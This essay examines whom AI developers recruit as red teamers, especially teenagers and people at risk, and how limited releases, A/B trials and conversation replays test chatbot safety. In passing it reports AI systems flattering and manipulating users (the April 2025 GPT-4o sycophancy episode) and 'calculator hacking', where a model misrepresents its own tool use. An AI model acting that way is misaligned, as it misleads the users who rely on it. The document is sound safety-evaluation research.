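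It was also hard to get findings about users considered. When the researchers asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers such as "only consumers". One company recruited users, but it picked aggressive ones to act as attackers. A specialist on a government project worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and tried to get the model to repeat them. A tester using that list would have had no keyword for reporting an answer that would frighten a lonely teenager.

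Red teaming also tended to begin after the product was built, when changes were expensive. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win because this would save trouble later. Asking vulnerable people to test at that stage is hard to justify, because they may suffer distress to produce findings that the company has already decided not to use.

One company, which was building a chatbot for psychological support, behaved better. Psychologists had supplied the kind of questionnaires they used with patients, but people found these confusing or tiresome when a chatbot delivered them, so the company shortened them. The psychologists' knowledge of patients had not enabled them to predict how people would react to the same questions from a chatbot. When a user showed signs of distress during testing, staff offered to meet them in person and arranged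 for a counsellor to follow up. The employee who described this saw it as a duty because the users were helping the company.

Outside testers have even less influence. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, drew on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public events. It found that public events let people test systems that companies had already built but gave them no say in how companies build them. Companies rarely told the consultants they hired which problems had been fixed. One consultant knew the company might use the test prompts to update its filters but never learned whether it had.

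Confidentiality agreements also led some consultants not to tell the company about a safety issue, because doing so might have prevented them from writing about it publicly later. Agreements meant to let a developer share an unfinished model freely could therefore keep the developer from learning about safety issues.

The people Singh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whom to recruit. One complained that companies took people "off the street" without training them in testing, and asked why anyone should trust the results. Others valued ordinary users for knowledge that specialists lacked. A community-college student at the DEF CON contest asked a model about her home town in India, which she said even Google didn't know, and got an answer that could have described anywhere. She needed no technical training to think of the question. The two views are compatible if a developer teaches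 recruits how to document a failure and lets them decide what to ask.

### What young testers have done so far

*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes an earlier study in which young people examined AI systems made by their peers. The young auditors identified potentially harmful biases, thought critically about them, and came to better understand AI's effects on society. Auditing here means giving a system many inputs and looking for patterns in its outputs. It is similar to red teaming but doesn't have to involve trying to provoke the system.

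The result shows that teenagers can do this kind of work, at least in an educational setting, but not that they find failures adults miss in a commercial assistant. The systems they tested came from other young people, so no AI company had anything to fix. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* also cites studies in which ordinary users found biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. Research of that kind has mostly left out young people, so the 2025 study looked at how they explore the limitations of several types of AI system.

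Some exercises that sound like youth testing involve no young people. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes an exercise at TrustCon, a conference on online safety, where the testers were professionals, academics, campaigners and regulators. They played users of a "virtual therapist" and of a history tutor called "Ask the Historian".

The adults did find failures that matter for young users. One tester, playing someone with depression, asked for the tallest buildings in New York and got a list. Another got a meal plan under 1,000 calories a day, which could encourage an eating disorder. Models that had kept to appropriate limits in English gave unrequested advice on infidelity in Spanish. Weedon and colleagues do not report that any developer changed its product as a result, and they note that some of the harms did not match the risks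 companies usually worry about.

The list of buildings closely resembles the answer about bridges that child-safety practitioners criticised in the interviews by Cha and colleagues. Two groups of adults found the same kind of failure without putting a suicidal teenager in front of a chatbot. If adults can find a failure, a developer has no good reason to expose a young person to it. Developers should instead ask teenagers about things adults are bad at guessing, such as which answers teenagers would stop reading, what slang they would use, or whether an offer to "talk to a trusted adult" sounds like help or a threat.

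### Whom to recruit directly and whom to reach through others

A developer can start from the task and ask who could do it without unreasonable risk. The following division is one workable option, based on the problems these studies describe.

| Group | How to involve them | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in general | Directly, with their own agreement and a parent's | Everyday conversations about school, friends and health; judging whether answers are clear and whether they would follow them |
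| Young adults who had a crisis as teenagers | Directly, after screening | Writing realistic opening messages; judging answers to them |
| Adults with past mental illness who are now stable | Directly, after screening | The same, for the illness they know |
| Members of stigmatised groups | Directly, with a choice of topics | Testing for prejudice against their own group or another one |
| People in a crisis now | Through helpline staff, clinicians and people who have recovered | None during the crisis |
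| Teenagers who cannot safely ask a parent | Through social workers, youth workers and case records | None, unless an ethics board approves another form of consent |
| Anyone asked to test for images of child abuse | Only through legally authorised organisations | Specialist work for trained adults |

Young adults are a useful compromise for testing the most dangerous subjects. A 20-year-old who was suicidal at 15 can consent without a parent and remembers the experience better than most clinicians can imagine it. But memories change, and teenagers' slang and habits change even faster. If the young adult writes test messages as an imaginary teenager, a real teenager could check the wording of a harmless message from that character without seeing the one about suicide.

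A small group can be enough for a useful test. Stratified testing would set aside 59 conversations to catch a 5 percent failure rate, and 15 people could hold them at four conversations each, as in the Korean study. If each person's conversations slightly resemble one another (an *r* of 0.1 in the formula for effective numbers), the developer would need about 77 conversations and 20 people. Even at $75 an hour for two and a half hours each, pay for those 20 people would total $3,750. Supervision, recruitment and aftercare would make up most of the cost.

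Teenagers would need to join while the product can still change, for example when designers are deciding how alerts to parents work. A youth panel that met several times could also comment on the criteria raters use, which would give young people some influence over what counts as a bad answer. But the same people should not do all the testing, because a panel that meets for a year becomes more expert and less like other users.

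### Screening, pay and aftercare

Screening should be used to match each person to a suitable task, and to exclude someone completely only as a last resort. Somebody with trauma symptoms might safely comment on a written rule for how a chatbot answers questions about abuse, but not spend 45 minutes provoking it into mocking victims. A clinician should choose the task with the person. The developer's product team should not see the answers to medical screening questions, because people would then have a reason to hide symptoms to get the work.

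Kim and colleagues gave participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or $15 to $19 an hour. Cha and colleagues gave child-safety practitioners a $75 gift card for 50 to 60 minutes. The gap partly reflects local wages, since the studies took place in different countries. But a developer that pays a social worker for knowledge of abused children, and pays someone who was abused as a child as an unskilled labourer, shows that it respects the social worker's knowledge more. Kim and colleagues argue that pay should recognise experience and emotional effort as well as time. Teenagers' pay should be fair, but not so high that a family in debt feels unable to refuse.

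Pay should never depend on how many harmful answers a tester obtains. Kim and colleagues recommend counting good answers as achievements too, partly because people who searched only for insults found the work harder to bear. Counting good answers would also make the results more useful, since developers need examples of answers that a frightened or stigmatised person found helpful. Participants in their study complained that the chatbots had many ways to insult them but only a few stock phrases for defending them.

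Testers are only free to stop if they lose nothing by stopping. In the Korean study, everyone received full pay no matter when they stopped, and one person finished ten minutes early. Teenagers may need more than guaranteed pay, because it is difficult to walk out on an adult. It would be easier for them to press a button that ends the session without having to give a reason. A supervisor should also watch for distress instead of waiting for the tester to mention it.

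In a debriefing straight after the session, a developer can explain that a chatbot repeats patterns from its training data and that its insults are not a judgement of the person. Kim and colleagues think some of this teaching should come before the task, because several participants treated the chatbot as an authority. They also offered contact details for free counselling for a week. Reactions can appear later, so a developer should check on people again after a week and after a month, and limit how often anyone repeats the work. None of these measures has been proved to work on its own, because the study used them together and had no comparison group.

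### What to publish about the pool

A system card could describe the pool in half a page without naming anyone. The most useful facts would be:

- how many testers belonged to each age group, country, language and other group the developer had decided to cover, with very small groups merged to protect privacy
- how many people applied, how many the developer screened out and why, and how many stopped early
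- what they had to do, for how long and for what pay
- which groups it reached only through advisers or stand-ins
- how testers' distress changed, and what support they received
- which of their findings led to a change, and which the developer rejected

The number of people screened out matters because it shows which users the pool doesn't represent. If a developer reports testing with 40 people who have had depression but turned away another 60 who were still unwell, its results may not apply to users who are currently unwell. Publishing rejected findings would be less comfortable for the company, but testers would at least learn what happened to their work. The confidentiality agreement should protect the unreleased model and leave testers free to discuss their own treatment and, after a set period, any danger that the company has not fixed.

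### The burden on people who have already been harmed

The most serious objection to such recruitment is that victims are asked to repair the product that may hurt them. The Korean participants became more distressed within an hour, and the same few people may keep getting similar requests. One researcher interviewed by Singh and colleagues said that companies often ask people who work on online violence against women to test their systems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites research showing that companies tend to consult affected groups without giving them any power over decisions. On this view, companies use these people's pain to improve their own reputations.

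Excluding teenagers and people at risk from testing also harms users. If nobody who understands a failure tests for it, it will reach users who never agreed to take part, aren't paid and have no psychologist monitoring them. It is also patronising to decide that capable adults are too fragile for work they want to do. Most of the Korean participants wanted more time, and several had welcomed a rare chance to talk openly about discrimination.

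This reply justifies recruitment only if the testers find problems that safer methods would miss, and only if the company acts on what they find. Whether they find such problems is still uncertain, because the best study of the harm to testers had no outsiders for comparison. A better study would recruit both members of a stigmatised group and outsiders, and randomly assign each person to test for prejudice against that group or a different one. Raters who didn't know who had written each prompt would count the failures that only one group had found, and the researchers would measure the testers' distress for several months. If well-briefed outsiders found nearly everything, developers could spare the people at risk. Otherwise, developers would know which failures they might miss without them, and could weigh those against the distress.

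The second condition is within a company's control. Before recruiting anyone, it can name the person who will receive the findings, set aside time to make changes and promise a reply to every tester. A company that isn't prepared to do this should not recruit people at risk, however carefully it would look after them during the session.

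## Limited release to real users as a form of testing

Even a developer that recruits well will have a few hundred testers, or a few thousand at most, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users. A group that small can't resemble all those users in every way that matters, and nobody can recruit testers for a crisis that hasn't started yet. On one view, the only representative test is therefore a limited release, in which a developer gives a new model to a small share of real users and monitors the results before giving it to everyone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such field tests with drug trials, which can start small and controlled and then expand to uncover side effects.

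### How a trial with randomly chosen users works

The usual method is an A/B test, in which software picks accounts at random to receive the new model while a comparison group keeps the old one. In a large trial, both groups will contain about the same share of teenagers, people in debt and people who are drunk or suicidal, even though nobody has counted them. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

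OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests that the company runs with a small number of users once a model has passed its safety checks. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

If a company gave a new model to one in every thousand of its billion users, a million people would get it. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of users would supply about 1,000 of those people without recruitment. If the model seriously failed one user in 100,000 each week, about ten people would encounter the failure in the first week, whereas a pool of 300 testers would almost certainly miss it.

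The developer would still have to find those ten cases among millions of conversations and decide whether the new model caused them. Suppose the developer finds 20 failures with the new model and ten in an equally large group with the old one. If the two models were equally safe, chance alone would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

A developer should decide before the trial which results would stop it, because a bad result is easy to explain away once a launch date is near. The threshold for stopping should be low for serious harms. A developer that checks the growing results ten times, and stops whenever a difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level, will wrongly stop a model that is as safe as the one it is compared with about 19 percent of the time. That error rate is reasonable when the harm is encouragement of suicide and a false alarm only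 delays a launch. OpenAI does not mention any stopping thresholds in its description of its A/B tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version did well in a trial with real users but turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

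The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which steered the model towards answers users liked. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The evidence before the launch was mixed. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not explicitly tested for it by hand, and some of the experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

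OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the experts' "vibe checks" on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

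In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to let more users test models before release. Its fuller account three days later showed that users had already tried the model and liked it, so more testers of the same kind would not have helped. OpenAI then said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good, and would add tests for sycophancy.

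### Why trial users approved a failure

Neither account gives the size or length of the trial. If OpenAI chose the users at random, as is normal in an A/B test, those users represented ChatGPT's users better than any recruited pool could, yet they still approved of what turned out to be a failure.

One reason is that users' approval is a poor measure of whether a response is good for them. Somebody who asks whether to send an angry resignation letter may enjoy being told that the letter is brave and press thumbs-up, but the rating does not record what happens at work the next day. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model, so a trial that relied on the same ratings was unlikely to reveal their flaws. The experts applied a different standard. They knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and their unease was informative because it disagreed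 with the ratings.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the share of answers that users like rises from 60 to 62 percent for almost everyone, but falls from 60 to 20 percent for one user in 500. The overall share still rises by about 1.9 percentage points. As with stratified testing, a developer could detect the fall by measuring that group separately, but only if it knew which users to include.

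Some harms also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, argues that psychological effects such as "AI psychosis" come from patterns of interaction over time, not from any single answer. A month before the update, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presented research with the MIT Media Lab that included a longitudinal controlled study of chatbots' psychological and social effects. But OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its launch process.

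Real use exposed the sycophancy within three days of the rollout, so what OpenAI measured was a bigger problem than whom it tested. A better trial would follow people for several weeks and ask some of them whether they regretted acting on the assistant's advice. Reviewers could also read random conversations from both groups without knowing which model wrote the answers.

### Ordinary people under observation

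Field testing can collect this kind of information on a smaller scale. *Reality Check* (2025) describes it as observing people over several sessions as they use an AI system under partly controlled conditions. Unlike most users in an A/B test, the participants know they are taking part, and researchers can ask them questions afterwards.

The NIST pilot mentioned earlier is part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the agency's report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. According to NIST, field testing is meant to show whether, how often and for whom an interaction has good or bad effects.

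The scripts were short; the one for the television application had three prompts, all about the series *Friends*. Field testers began with a conversation on any subject. They then used the applications for a show, a meal and a trip they chose themselves, continued until they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire. The table shows NIST's risk scores out of 10 for three of the applications. Each row covers a different application and task, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

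| Application | Scripted prompts, scored by annotators | Red teaming, scored by annotators | Field testing, scored by annotators | Field testers' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television chatbot | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The television chatbot shows what field testing can add. Annotators gave its scripted answers the best possible score for quality. Field testers also gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but rated it 5 out of 10 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. It may have avoided spoilers by leaving out too much. The red teamers' questionnaire had no question about helpfulness, so their answers could not have revealed this problem.

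The meal planner had the opposite pattern, scoring badly on scripted prompts and well with field testers. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, that the model may handle automated single prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. For both the meal and travel planners, field testers also gave lower risk scores than the annotators who read their conversations. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap is still a reason not to treat user satisfaction as proof that an answer is sound.

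The pilot was too small to reveal rare problems. Greenberg and colleagues had questionnaire answers from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. A problem that affects fewer than about 15 percent of users could easily have missed all 19 field testers. The red-teaming event was larger and enrolled 457 people, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was open only to US residents aged 18 or over.

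The later *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes following a panel of people through repeated sessions to see how effects accumulate. This could reveal a growing dependence on the assistant that a single questionnaire or thumbs-up rating would miss. But people who agree to weeks of observation may be unusually organised, or may avoid subjects they would discuss with an assistant in private.

### How conversations about crises become new tests

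After a release, developers can study conversations that they could not have arranged by recruiting testers. OpenAI uses these conversations, along with other evidence, to map types of harm and write detailed guides to good and bad answers. Outside clinicians review the guides, and OpenAI then trains the model to follow them and measures the results in tests and in real use.

The relevant conversations are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations involve a crisis, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 conversations, and only about 8 percent of these will involve a crisis. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people, so the developer also needs prepared tests of difficult cases.

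In October 2025, OpenAI published results for an update to GPT-5. Automated graders judged answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The first column of figures in the table shows how often they found the answers fully acceptable. The other columns show how much the rate of unacceptable answers fell.

| Subject | Acceptable answers in difficult tests, before and after | Fall in unacceptable answers in those tests (own calculation) | Estimated fall in real use | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
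|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50% → 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. Clinicians saw the smallest gains, although they compared the update with an older model. The automated graders and the training relied on the same guides, so the graders may have rewarded the model for learning the guides' wording as well as their purpose. The clinicians' ratings help check for this. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests that future models must take.

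Experience with real users also led to longer tests. In 2025, OpenAI said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, and then built a test from long, realistic conversations in which failure was especially likely. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced further tests that simulate extended conversations.

Danger can also build up across separate chats, as with the teenager who mentions a bad grade on Monday and asks about bridges on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry serious warning signs between chats. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many answers were still unsafe.

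Anthropic tests new models by having them continue conversations that people shared through its feedback button, which an older Claude sometimes handled badly. In those of these conversations that involved mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. In prepared multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rates were 86 percent for Opus 4.5 and 56 percent for Opus 4.1.

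On sycophancy, Opus 4.5 scored far better than Opus 4.1 when another model played the user, but it corrected course appropriately in only 10 percent of older real conversations. Anthropic attributes the low figure to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. The company had not selected conversations in which the earlier answers were bad, so the 10 percent is not comparable with the 91 percent. Even so, a developer that tested only with simulated users would have seen only the good result.

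### Replaying conversations before a release

A developer can also test a new model on real conversations without releasing it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 by having it rewrite the last reply in past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports on about 1.3 million conversations from four earlier releases.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the replay method's predictions with what happened after launch. Among 13 kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change in 12, while tests made of difficult prompts predicted it in seven. The method's estimated rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but one was too low by a factor of 21. That estimate was for "calculator hacking", in which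 a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2.

Replaying alone would not have settled the GPT-4o case. It could have shown that replies had become more flattering if someone had thought to measure flattery, but it generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how a month of such replies affects a person. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

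Outsiders generally can't check the results with the same data, because OpenAI and other companies have to keep users' conversations private. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were less accurate but still useful. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

### The objection that users become test subjects

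Most people who use an assistant don't know that they may be part of an experiment. OpenAI's account of its A/B tests doesn't mention asking users for permission or telling them afterwards. Random sampling makes a trial representative but also hard to defend, because the sample includes minors and people in crisis by default. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, a trial with a million weekly users would include about 1,500 people with signs of suicidal planning.

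NIST requires approval from its Research Protections Office before it enrols anyone in an ARIA test, even when the task is planning a meal. But a company can give a new model to far more people, on far more dangerous subjects, without comparable outside approval.

Defenders of trials can answer that a full release without a trial is also an experiment, with more subjects and no comparison group. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on a service with 500 million weekly users and did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If a model is going to harm people, it is better to discover this in a trial with a million users, because fewer people are exposed than in a full release.

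This is a good argument for a trial over an immediate full release, but it doesn't justify running the trial without asking for consent. The argument also holds only if the trial can detect harm. A developer who measures only whether users like the answers exposes vulnerable people to a risk without learning whether they were harmed.

### What each protection costs

The most direct solution is to ask for volunteers. After the sycophancy case, OpenAI said it would in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users interested in giving feedback. Volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and skilled than the average user, and may look for faults because they know they are testing. Suppose 1 percent of users are in a vulnerable state, and 2 percent of those users volunteer, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. Vulnerable users would then make up only 0.25 percent of the trial. Randomly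 assigning volunteers to the two models would keep the comparison fair, but the result would apply only to people like them.

Requiring permission to use conversations has a similar drawback. For its replays, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. It also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects that embarrass or frighten them most, so leaving these chats out protects their privacy but could hide some of the most important failures.

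A developer can also exclude accounts that it thinks belong to minors. If 10 percent of users are minors and the system recognises 80 percent of them, minors will still make up about 2 percent of the trial. These will tend to be teenagers who write like adults or have lied about their age, so they don't represent the others. Any trial on Anthropic's adults-only claude.ai would have the same gap by design, because Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. If an assistant does serve teenagers, those left out of the trial will first use the new model in the full release, before the developer has any evidence from people their age, unless the developer withholds it from them.

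People in crisis are harder to exclude because someone who is well on the first day of a trial may be suicidal on the fifth. A developer could instead switch a conversation to an older, better-tested model as soon as the user shows signs of distress. OpenAI already redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models. Switching models would protect people whose distress the system recognises, but the developer would learn little about how the new model responds to them. Most of the trial's remaining evidence on crises would come from people whose distress the system had missed.

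An independent review board outside the product team could insist on a low stopping threshold, a measure of welfare and a notice to participants when the trial ends. It could also decide when a change is minor enough to test without asking each user. Independent review doesn't by itself remove anyone from the sample, but a cautious board might exclude every vulnerable group, leaving the developer with a safe trial of the people least likely to be harmed. A board could avoid this by approving the trial in stages, first with adult volunteers and then with a small group of teenagers who have agreed to take part and have their parents' permission, before any teenager receives the model by default.
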